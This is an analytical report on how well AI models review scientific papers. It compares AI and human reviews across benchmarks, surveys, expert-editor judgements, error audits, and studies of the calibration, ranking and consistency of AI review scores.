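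One paper compared a new program for simulating molecules, trained on 133 examples, with a rival trained on 133,500. All three AI reviews criticised that comparison. GPT-5.2's review said the test data might be too similar to the training data, while the other two recommended training both programs on equal amounts of data. The scientist who assessed the reviews said that, even together, they missed many substantial points that a human had raised.

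The roughly sixfold gap between AI pairs and human pairs (20.9% against 3.4%) overstates the difference, because the share of similar pairs falls as reviews get longer, and the human reviews are longer. If two reviewers make four criticisms each and share one, one pair in 16 matches (6%). If they make eight each and share two, two pairs in 64 match (3%), even though each reviewer has still repeated a quarter of the other's points. Multiplying the shares by the average number of items in a review roughly corrects for this. An AI item then matches about 0.9 items in another AI's review, and a human item matches about 0.3 in another human's, a threefold gap. The share of similar human pairs is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from zero to 8%, but the interval for AI pairs (16% to 25%) lies well above it.

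A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the points in a given human review, and a second human reviewer raised 26%. The three AI reviewers together commented on the same parts of the paper as 83% of the human points, but made the same criticism for only 46%. If these three models replaced the three human reviewers, authors would get comments on mostly the same sections and figures but lose about half of the specific criticisms.

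Kim and colleagues also simulated mixed panels, using 53 papers with three reviews of each kind. They counted the fully positive items that only one member of the panel had raised:

| Panel | All items per paper | Fully positive and raised by one reviewer only |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 1.8 |

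Replacing one human with an AI reviewer did not reduce the amount of useful, distinct feedback, and it left 17% less to read. Replacing all three humans halved that feedback. However, this measure puts AI panels at a disadvantage because a serious flaw that all three models report adds nothing to the count. If repeats are included, three AIs produced about 7.5 fully positive items per paper, and three humans produced about 11.

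### PeerReview Bench

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be impractical, so the team turned its data into an automatic test called PeerReview Bench. It covers 78 of the papers and excludes four whose human reviews contained no fully positive items. The test measures recall, the share of fully positive human items that the AI reviewer also raises, and precision, the share of the AI reviewer's items that a model judge rates as fully positive.

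The table includes the best models tested with a limit of five items, followed by three public reviewing tools. One of these tools is CMU Paper Reviewer, which the team built from the study's software and offers to authors who want comments before they submit.

| AI reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Items per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% | 4.7 |
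| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% | 3.6 |
| CMU Paper Reviewer (GPT-5.4, up to 15 items) | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6% | 7.4 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 59.8% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 11.1 |
| OpenAIReview | 57.6% | 41.0% | 47.9% | 18.6 |

Newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 22.6%, about half that of Gemini 3.0 Pro. Both raised fewer items and had lower recall than their predecessors.

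Kim and colleagues see substantial room for improvement in these scores, but recall is low partly because the test limits each reviewer to five items, while a paper has ten fully positive human items on average. Raising the limit to 15 increased GPT-5.4's recall from 27% to 42% with no loss of precision. Human reviewers would not score highly either, because they seldom repeat each other's criticisms.

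The published results only cover models up to the first half of 2026. A more recent study suggests that training can help even very small models. Ryu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on ICLR papers and rewarded it for a high F1, so it had to find the serious problems without raising unsound ones. Its score also improved on a version of PeerReview Bench restricted to the papers' main text, although it had not trained on reviews from the natural sciences.

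The precision figures need more caution than the recall figures. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's items fully positive, while the model judge gave it a precision of 88.9% on nearly the same papers. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 53.1% and 75.5%, and for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 50.2% and 53.4%. The judge's figures exceed the scientists' by much more for some models than for others, so the judge can't reliably rank the models on precision.

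The judge's instructions explain some of its leniency. The scientists were told to reject an item if any part of it seemed doubtful, while the judge was told to accept it if the main point held up, even if a detail was wrong, and to treat almost anything that would improve the paper as significant. Technical language may also have made the judge more lenient. When the team examined GPT-5.4 as a judge, it found 13 items that the model had accepted and both scientists had rejected. AI reviewers had written ten of them.

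This affects the claim that 95.5% of CMU Paper Reviewer's criticisms are correct, significant and well supported. That figure comes from an AI model's ratings, and the 45 scientists did not rate the reviews behind it. The tool did score far above its two competitors with the same AI judge, which is some evidence that it makes fewer poor criticisms. *Expert Annotation Study*, a summary on the tool's website, pairs the 95.5% with an average of 4.7 items per paper, but the full results show that the two figures come from different settings. The setting with 95.5% precision produced 7.4 items per paper, while the one that produced 4.7 ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and had a precision of 71.5%.

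## Do authors and editors prefer AI reviews to human ones?

At AAAI's 2026 conference, authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human ones on most criteria. In a separate experiment, three former journal editors usually chose an AI review over one by a well-paid expert. But authors at EMBO, a European life-science organisation, rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. These studies used different models and different raters, some of whom had not read the papers.

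### The AAAI-26 survey

Every paper in full review at AAAI-26 received at least two human reviews and one labelled AI review from the conference's staged GPT-5 system. Biswas and colleagues asked authors, reviewers, senior committee members and area chairs to rate statements about each review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones.

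AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria and worse on three. The table shows the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages, as gaps between the average ratings:

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
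| Suggesting improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |

A gap of 0.67 is two thirds of the distance from "neutral" to "agree". All nine gaps were statistically significant.

Of the people who rated AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not, while 61.5% expected them to be useful in future. Among the reviewers and other committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

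Authors were divided on whether the AI review raised important points that the human reviews left out, with 34.4% agreeing and 37.6% disagreeing. Some of the extra thoroughness may therefore have been points that authors considered unimportant or had already read in another review.

The survey also drew 320 usable written comments, which GPT-5.4 sorted into themes. Respondents most often praised the AI reviews for turning criticisms into revisions authors could carry out. Their most frequent complaint was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact, followed by nitpicking. They also complained about excessive length, misreadings and a poor grasp of particular research areas. One author, who was impressed overall, wrote that the review "sometimes leaned toward exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization".

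### How far the survey can be trusted

The University of Texas at Austin's study notice, *Assessing the Quality of Human- and AI-Generated Peer Reviews at AAAI 2026* (2025), describes the survey as optional, anonymous and unpaid. Respondents knew which reviews were AI-generated. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, roughly one for every 40 papers, and area chairs returned only 12. Of those who rated AI reviews, 57.8% said they had expected them to be useful, so people who already liked the idea of AI reviews may have been more willing to answer.

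The overall averages are also hard to compare because authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors judge reviews more harshly than committee members do, this alone would make human reviews look worse. Biswas and colleagues therefore compared the ratings within each group and found larger differences between human and AI reviews among authors than among committee members.

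Authors also had a reason to resent the human reviews, which came with ratings of their papers, while the AI review contained no score or recommendation. Those rejected in the first phase received the survey with the decision. But resentment can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough. Ratings of human reviews varied more, which fits the common experience of getting one careful review and one careless one.

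In an earlier and much smaller study, Liang, Zhang and colleagues gave researchers comments from GPT-4, and 57.4% considered them helpful or very helpful. That is close to the 53.9% at AAAI-26, even though GPT-5 is a far stronger model. The two figures come from different questions put to different groups, so they can't show whether satisfaction has changed.

### Claude against well-paid experts

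The AAAI-26 survey compared AI reviews with those of busy volunteers. King and Worthington wanted a harder test, so they took their human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics comments on their drafts before they submit to a journal. The service has specialists choose reviewers from other universities, pays the reviewers well, and asks them to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice. Of 74 authors who answered a survey a week after receiving a review, 88% rated its quality high or very high.

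The experiment covered 124 submissions from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews (ten submissions had two). Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it had the anonymised paper and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers, but no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a prompt written for the purpose and access to the web, which it searched an average of 12.4 times per review.

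GPT-5.5 then compared each human review with the AI review of the same paper. It judged every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. According to 凤凰网's *陶哲轩尴尬了，哈佛研究显示AI审稿比专家强* (2026), a Chinese news report, the matched AI reviews won all 134 comparisons and the tuned ones won 132, with no consistent winner in the other two.

GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews in seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. Another Chinese report, 新浪网's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), describes the widest gaps. For sources, the human reviews averaged 4.73 out of 10 and the tuned AI reviews 9.55. Much depended on web access, without which Claude won only 62% of the comparisons on sources. For figures and tables, the human reviews averaged 2.95 and the AI reviews 7.57.

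The human reviews scored low on figures partly because many of them didn't mention the figures. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong with the figures may reasonably skip them, so a low score doesn't always mean bad advice.

### What the former editors chose

GPT-5.5's verdicts could be biased towards another model's work, so King and Worthington also asked three former editors of leading journals to compare reviews. In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) reports that each editor judged ten randomly selected pairs side by side without knowing who had written which review. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%), and one editor chose it every time. According to Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, the editors didn't know that either review came from a model.

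This is the best evidence in the study that people prefer the AI reviews, but it rests on only ten papers, and a different ten could have produced a noticeably different result. The editors agreed with each other 80% of the time, which implies that all three judged the same ten pairs. Together, the figures mean that they unanimously preferred the AI review on seven papers and disagreed on three, including one where two of the editors preferred the human review.

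新浪网 emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 (87%) more often than with one another. This agreement reflects how often the editors preferred the AI review, because GPT-5.5 almost always chose it. A judge that ignored the text and always picked the AI review would also have scored 87%.

Another limitation is that the editors judged the reviews without reading the papers, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). An editor who hasn't read the paper can usually see whether a review is organised, specific and constructive, but will find it much harder to tell whether the review has identified the main weakness or concentrated on secondary ones.

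In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) objects to the editors' verdict mainly because he thinks people who haven't read a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers can't properly assess a review's scientific depth. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. This is a serious objection, because an outsider would miss many of the faults that specialists found in AI reviews of *Nature*-family papers, such as ignoring a field's conventions.

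### Other explanations for the AI reviews' success

King and Worthington ran several checks on the result, according to Sina (新浪网). To test whether length could explain it, they looked only at the 44 pairs in which the two reviews had similar word counts, and the AI review won all of them.

Style was another possible explanation, so Claude rewrote all 134 human reviews to read like AI reviews while keeping their arguments. The rewritten reviews still lost every comparison, and their average score fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. GPT-5.5 was evidently not just responding to Claude's phrasing.

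To check whether weak reviews had lowered the human average, the researchers took the top-scoring 40% of human reviews and, from these, the 28 pairs in which the human came closest to the AI. No human review won. Claude may also have learned about the older papers from versions published before its training ended, but this probably made little difference. In the matched condition, its reviews scored 8.2 on average for papers from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 for those from 2025 and 2026.

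In a further 416 comparisons, Claude and GPT models swapped roles as reviewer and judge. AI reviews won over 90% of these, whichever model judged. Dolan also reports a check in which the judge received the full manuscript as well as the two reviews. The AI review won at least 132 of those 134 comparisons, and the human review again won none.

These checks rule out several simple explanations, but models may still share standards for what deserves criticism. If GPT-5.5 tends to look for the same problems as Claude, it will rate Claude's points highly even when the wording changes, and swapping one model for another won't reveal the bias. Li raises this concern, citing Baumann and colleagues' argument that models think alike. Of the checks, only the editors' comparison of ten pairs doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

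Erz also passes on criticisms from other researchers who examined the paper's appendix. They found that nearly all the submissions were quantitative, although the collection includes some purely qualitative work. They also objected that a language model had produced the list of areas on which the judge compared the reviews. This could have favoured the broad coverage that models provide. It matters less for the editors' result, because the editors gave an overall verdict on each pair. Erz doesn't dispute that models review papers well, and he uses them on his own drafts.

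### Which reviews made more false statements about the papers?

A separate audit compared the accuracy of the human reviews and Claude's matched reviews. The researchers split the reviews into individual claims, hid where each claim came from and had a model check it against the manuscript. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. For instance, a reviewer might write that the authors hadn't tested whether their result was robust when section 5 described those tests.

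According to EconoTimes, 152 of 956 assessments of claims in human reviews found an error (15.9%), compared with 57 of 1,039 for AI reviews (5.5%). 新浪网 reports that 64.2% of the human reviews and 37.1% of the AI reviews contained at least one false claim.

The checking model seems to have been reliable. When people rechecked 90 of its decisions, they agreed with 87, and in the other three it had wrongly found fault with Claude. The researchers also planted 258 claims altered to contradict the manuscript. The model caught all of them and correctly accepted all 258 true claims.

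This is stronger evidence than the judge's preferences, because the answer can be checked against the manuscript. It also differs from what earlier studies found. At AAAI-26, respondents thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely than the human ones to contain technical errors. In Seungone Kim's study of *Nature*-family papers, the top-rated human reviewer was correct more often than any of the three AI reviewers. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models in both studies, so some of the difference may be due to improvements in the models.

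But the studies also counted different kinds of error. The Harvard audit would catch a reviewer who overlooked a section of the paper, but not one who asked for an experiment that nobody in the field could perform. Kim's scientists could mark such a request as incorrect. A model that reads every page carefully should rarely overlook what a paper contains, but it may ask for impossible experiments as often as before.

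The tuned reviews cited 651 works with standard identifiers, and all of them existed. In a sample of 100 citations that the researchers could assess, 99 were relevant to the point they supported.

King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure whether revisions based on the reviews improved the papers, or the collective effects of journals switching to AI reviewing. EconoTimes adds that they did not evaluate editors' decisions to accept or reject papers, and that they want more evidence before anyone applies the results beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. They also disclose a conflict of interest because they helped to create and run rapidPeer, though a result in which its reviewers did worse than AI is unlikely to promote the service.

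Given these limits, Turner sensibly treats the experiment as evidence about reviews that help authors improve a draft, because that is what rapidPeer asks its reviewers to write. It doesn't show whether a model can advise an editor on which papers to publish.

### Comparisons at journals

Studies at scientific and medical journals have reached conflicting conclusions. King and Worthington cite two from 2026. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. The editors, who didn't know which reviews were AI-generated, rated the ones by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria. Rajakumar and colleagues compared ChatGPT's reviews with human reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points.

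AI reviews scored higher than human ones in an early comparison at the *BMJ* and its sister journals. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues reported preliminary results from 25 AI reviews and ten human reviews of five submissions. An experienced editor scored the reviews from 1 to 5 on each question in a standard list of eight. The AI reviews averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, against 2.70 for the human reviews. The AI reviews also scored higher on constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00) and on comments about writing, organisation, tables and figures (3.72 against 1.80).

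Five submissions and one editor are too few to establish much, and the abstract doesn't say whether the editor knew which reviews were AI-generated. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are also out of date. The team plans to extend the study to 200 submissions, add a second editor and ask authors what they think of both kinds of review. The authors' opinions would be especially valuable because few studies have compared what editors and authors think of the same reviews.

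In the EMBO study, Lemberger and colleagues (2026) surveyed authors who had compared AI reviews with human reviews from a service that assesses papers independently of any journal. By Li's account, respondents rated the human reviews better except for clarity and politeness. They overwhelmingly preferred using AI to check their own work before submission to having it replace human reviewers.

AI reviews did well with the cardiology editors and the former editors in the Harvard experiment, who didn't know which reviews were AI-generated, and also with the AAAI-26 respondents, who did. Knowing therefore doesn't explain the pattern. The choice of model and prompt may explain more. "ChatGPT" can mean anything from a free chatbot with a one-line prompt to a leading model with detailed instructions, and the five-stage AAAI-26 system found far more planted errors than a single prompt did.

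Whether the judge is an author or an editor probably matters too. The editors in these studies mostly preferred AI reviews, while authors preferred them at AAAI-26 but not at EMBO. Editors read dozens of reviews and may value a complete, orderly report, while authors know their paper well enough to notice when such a report has missed the point. But this doesn't fully explain the results, because the AAAI-26 authors were more impressed by the AI reviews than the committee members were.

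Differences between fields may explain why. AAAI papers tend to report computational experiments, and a model can check much of the reasoning from the text alone. Life scientists often need advice from someone who knows how experiments work in the laboratory. This explanation is a guess, because no study has yet tested the same AI reviewer with authors from both fields.

### When authors have to answer every point

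Li objects more broadly that none of these studies reproduces the normal process at a journal, where authors must respond to every comment. At AAAI-26, authors could answer the AI review but didn't have to do so point by point. RapidPeer reviews are advice on a draft, and authors can ignore them. In both settings, a long list of suggestions adds little to authors' work beyond the time it takes to read.

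At a journal, each additional comment creates work for the authors. Li describes an AI producing more than 30 bullet points on a paper he was reviewing, and imagines the authors' despair at having to answer them all. If each reply took ten minutes, 30 points would take five hours. Many replies take far longer, since a single new experiment can take a laboratory months.

Fichtl and colleagues conclude that the main value of current AI reviewers is breadth rather than better judgement. Authors who are free to choose among the suggestions can benefit by picking the best ones, but those who must satisfy an editor can't safely ignore the rest and may end up running analyses they consider pointless.

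Li concedes that authors might favour whichever review asks less of them, which would bias any survey of authors against AI. He replies that a lengthy review that misses the central scientific issues is far worse than a demanding one that finds them. He says that when researchers ask authors or reviewers whether AI reviews are better, the answer is "generally no". That goes further than the evidence allows, because the AAAI-26 survey, the largest of its kind, found that authors rated AI reviews higher on most criteria. Li predicts that these authors would have been less favourable if they had had to answer every point, which is plausible but untested.

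Biswas and colleagues think excessive length is easy to fix by limiting the output. But a shorter review is better only if it keeps the right criticisms, and their system's final reviews already left out some of the significance errors the system had found.

In Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, a handling editor describes two reviews that both seemed to be largely AI-written, although there was no proof. Both asked about the paper's ethical contribution, which already had a full paragraph, and recommended more statistical checks, which the paper was already full of. The editor thought the statistical suggestions were basically fine but unlikely to improve the paper much, and couldn't decide whether to reject the paper, ignore the reviews or look for new reviewers.

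## Can the scores that AI reviewers give be trusted?

Most conference reviews include a score, and the score can be wrong even when the comments are sound. AAAI left scores out of its official AI reviews in 2026, but reviewers who submit a model's text might submit its score too. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) cites two proposals for using AI scores officially, one to flag human reviewers whose scores differ widely from a model's and another to set acceptance thresholds for AI scores.

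### Calibration, discrimination and repeatability

A reviewer is well calibrated if their scores are at the right level on average. Discrimination is how well the scores separate better papers from worse ones. Repeatability is how often the same paper gets the same score when the same reviewer assesses it again. A reviewer can do well on one of these and badly on the others, as an invented example shows. Three reviewers each score four papers twice:

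| Paper | Deserved score | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 5, 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 6, 6 | 10, 10 | 9, 7 |

Reviewer A gives each paper the same score every time, but the scores are useless. If the conference accepts papers that score 6 or more, A lets in all four, including the one that deserves a 2. Asking A for more reviews wouldn't help, because A would repeat the same mistake. Reviewer B scores every paper two points too high but ranks them correctly, so subtracting two from every score would solve the problem. Reviewer C gives a paper a different score each time, but C's two scores average out to exactly what each paper deserves.

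Real papers have no known correct score, so researchers compare AI scores with human scores or with the conference's decision. Both are noisy, as the disagreement between the NeurIPS committees showed, so low agreement may be partly due to inconsistent human judgments.

### Calibration depends on the model and the prompt

Baumann and colleagues had two models score 60 ICLR 2026 papers from 1 to 10. GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 6.1, while the conference's reviewers averaged 4.3 before the rebuttals. On that scale, 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold and 8 means accept. The models gave these high scores even though the prompt included the line "only the best of the best papers get accepted".

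Some models score much more strictly than others. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Llama-3.3-70B scored papers between 1.5 and 2.4 points higher than people did, depending on the conference, but GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower. Most of the models were too generous, especially to weak papers, and most also reported more confidence in their reviews than human reviewers did.

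The differences are just as large among recent models. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 from 0 to 10. The averages ranged from 3.95 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 8.43 for Jev, a commercial program that returns probabilities instead of text. Haiku rated 7% of the papers "weak accept" or better, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated 17% that high, and the other four rated between 80% and 99% that high. None of these shares is close to the 27.4% of valid submissions that ICLR accepted in 2026.

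Outside machine learning, AI reviewers can be too harsh. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles already published in leading scientific and medical journals. Of the 800 reviews, 75.6% recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. Published articles can still have faults, so some of these recommendations may be justified. But a model that recommends major revision for every paper doesn't help an editor choose between them.

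Better instructions can bring an AI reviewer's average score closer to the human average without improving how it ranks papers. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) tried ten prompts with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024. One prompt added guidance for area chairs, including advice to choose the lower score when in doubt. With this prompt, the gap between the average AI and human scores fell from 1.46 points to 0.20, but the rank correlation with human scores rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. (Rank correlation is 1 if two reviewers put the papers in the same order and around 0 if their orders are unrelated.) Another prompt described past scores and told the model to lower its first rating, usually by about a point. This cut the gap to 0.05 points, but the rank correlation fell to 0.32.

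If an AI reviewer's average score matches the human average, this may show only that its developers chose suitable instructions. For example, Teo and colleagues found that AgentReview's scores lie mostly between 4 and 6. Its prompt discourages scores of 7 or higher before the rebuttal, which probably explains why there are so few.

### The AI Review Lottery

The best-known evidence that AI use affects real scores comes from *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), by Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues, who studied reviews from ICLR 2024. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time (also cited in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, 2026). Leysen and colleagues note that the conference was also more likely to accept a borderline paper if one of its reviews was AI-assisted.

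If AI use made no difference, the expected share would be 50%, so the effect on scores was small. The study also can't show how generous the models' own scores were, because many of these reviewers may have chosen the score themselves and used a model only for the text. It is now mainly of historical interest, since the models and how people use them have changed.

### Do better papers get higher scores?

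In the 60-paper test by Baumann and colleagues, AI and human scores had a correlation of only 0.15. Scores from two human reviewers of the same paper were about as weakly correlated, at 0.14 in this sample and 0.18 across all ICLR 2026 papers.

The same team also tested how well scores predicted the conference's decisions, using real ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram's detector had sorted into fully AI-generated ones and the rest. They used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every accepted paper outscored every rejected one. Adding two points to every score leaves the AUC unchanged, so it measures discrimination but not calibration.

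On 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the average human score had an AUC of 0.82 and the average AI score 0.71. But ICLR papers had about four reviews each and only 21% of all reviews were AI-generated, so the comparison was probably often between the average of three human scores and a single AI score. Averaging cancels some of the individual reviewers' errors, which gives the human scores an advantage.

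When the team kept only the 1,850 papers with at least two human and two AI reviews, the AUC was 0.80 for human scores and 0.75 for AI scores, narrowing the headline gap of 11 percentage points to 5. Papers had about four reviews each, so most of these comparisons would have been between two human and two AI reviews, though the team didn't equalise the numbers exactly.

Even the smaller gap is hard to interpret. Area chairs read these reviews before they decided, so the scores partly caused the decisions they appear to predict. If area chairs gave less weight to reviews that looked AI-generated, those scores would have a lower AUC even if they were just as good. Nobody knows how often the reviewer, rather than the model, picked the score on an AI-generated review.

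*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) avoided some of these problems by generating new reviews. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed the same 300 ICLR 2026 papers on similar topics. Of these, 100 had been rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted for oral presentation, which only a small minority of papers receive. All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none gave orals significantly higher scores than posters. The median human scores were 4.0 for rejected papers, 5.3 for posters and 6.5 for orals. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave rejected papers and posters about the same scores as human reviewers did, but gave orals lower scores. Gemini gave higher scores than human reviewers in all three groups.

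The human reviewers had an advantage here too, since each paper had several human scores and one from each model, and the human scores had helped decide which papers became orals. Another problem may have helped the models. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, points out that the public version of an accepted ICLR 2026 paper is the final one, which the authors revised after review, while the public version of a rejected paper is the one reviewers read. A model that reads the public files may therefore be comparing improved papers with unimproved ones.

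AI reviewers may also rank papers differently from human reviewers because they focus on different things. In their 12-model benchmark, Li and colleagues found that nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than people did. For GPT-5.4, the share was 15 percentage points lower. Several models wrote more about reproducibility than people did.

### Recent models compared with a third human reviewer

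Guo tested newer models on ICLR 2027 submissions in November 2026, before the conference made its decisions, so no model could have had access to the outcomes. Each paper had three human reviews. Guo picked one reviewer at random, averaged the other two reviewers' scores, and checked whether the model or the chosen reviewer agreed more closely with that average.

Claude Opus 5.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.44 with those of the two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for the third human's scores on the same 99 papers. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32 on 119 papers, compared with 0.14 for the third human. All three models had higher correlations than the third human, but the confidence intervals for the differences just include zero, so chance could explain the differences. Guo registered a further test against the conference's decisions, which are due on 16 December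 2026.

These results come from a separate question that asked each model for the paper's percentile among all submissions, not from the scores on the review form. The form had a scale from 1 to 4, and the 20 models that Guo tested gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. Human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers a 2. It also gave a 1 or a 2 to 16 of 20 papers that had won awards at major conferences and that it didn't recognise.

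A model's scores may thus not fully reflect how it ranks papers. On a small set of ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol's scores had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance, while the percentiles it assigned reached 0.66. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 0.84 and 0.92. Organisers who want a model's ranking of papers should apparently ask for percentiles rather than scores.

Results on papers with known decisions need some caution, because a model's training data may have included information about them. When Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 such papers, it recognised 28 and correctly named the first author in all 27 cases where it offered a name. The older Opus 4.6 stated in its reviews that it recognised 11 papers, and it accepted all of them, although its usual acceptance rates implied about five. Four of the 11 had been rejected by the conference or withdrawn.

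### Reviewing the same paper again

In October 2026 Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland published a study of how consistently AI reviewers score the same paper. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that they had models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each, which produced nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%.

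Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. A model with a 94% chance of giving a paper its usual score each time would do so ten times in a row for only 54% of papers. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Voss's view that a reviewer has failed at a basic level if their score for the same paper rises by even one point within a week seems too strict, since human reviewers of the same paper hardly agree at all. A one-point change matters mostly for papers near the acceptance threshold.

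Other tests found similar variation. In the study by Leysen and colleagues, when Jev and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were asked for a rating without a written review, they changed their rating on a second attempt for 5% to 6% of papers. In the other settings, the rate was between 10% and 38%. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), six models each reviewed ten papers ten times. The scores a model gave the same paper had a standard deviation of about half a point for four of the models, and 0.85 and 1.24 points for the other two.

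Real models can also behave like Reviewer A. In *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), one model gave the same answers in all ten runs of a test on 100 samples, but only 31% of those answers were correct. Taking the majority answer over ten runs improved average accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points across all the models and prompts. Repeated reviews can turn up more errors in a paper, as Teo and colleagues found, but they are less useful for correcting a verdict when the model keeps making the same mistake.

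A model can also be consistent because it rejects everything. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models grade research on open scientific problems. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Astra's verdicts on whether a submission passed both of the first two criteria never varied, because it failed every submission.

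### New versions of the same model

Developers replace their models every few months, and a new version can judge by a very different standard. Guo had Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 5.5, released in September, review the same 183 randomly chosen submissions. Opus 4.6 gave 62% of them a 3 or 4, the scores in favour of acceptance, while Opus 5.5 gave those scores to only 10%. No paper moved from reject to accept. The drop between two Gemini models was slightly larger. Gemini 3.8 Flash favoured accepting 68% of 60 papers, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen favoured accepting 15%.

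Random variation can't explain this. When Guo ran the same version twice on about two dozen papers, between one and five of them crossed the acceptance threshold. Even when told that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions, Opus 4.6 favoured 92% of the papers in a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 favoured 12%.

To find the cause, Guo removed the scores from each version's reviews and had both versions score the remaining criticisms. Criticisms by Opus 5.5 led to far lower scores than those by Opus 4.6, whichever version did the scoring. After the reviews were rewritten to remove emotive or evaluative wording, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A third model checked these weaknesses against the text of 30 of the papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. Opus 5.5 seems to be harsher largely because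 it finds more faults, most of them real. It is a more thorough critic, and its lower scores don't mean that the papers have become worse since February.

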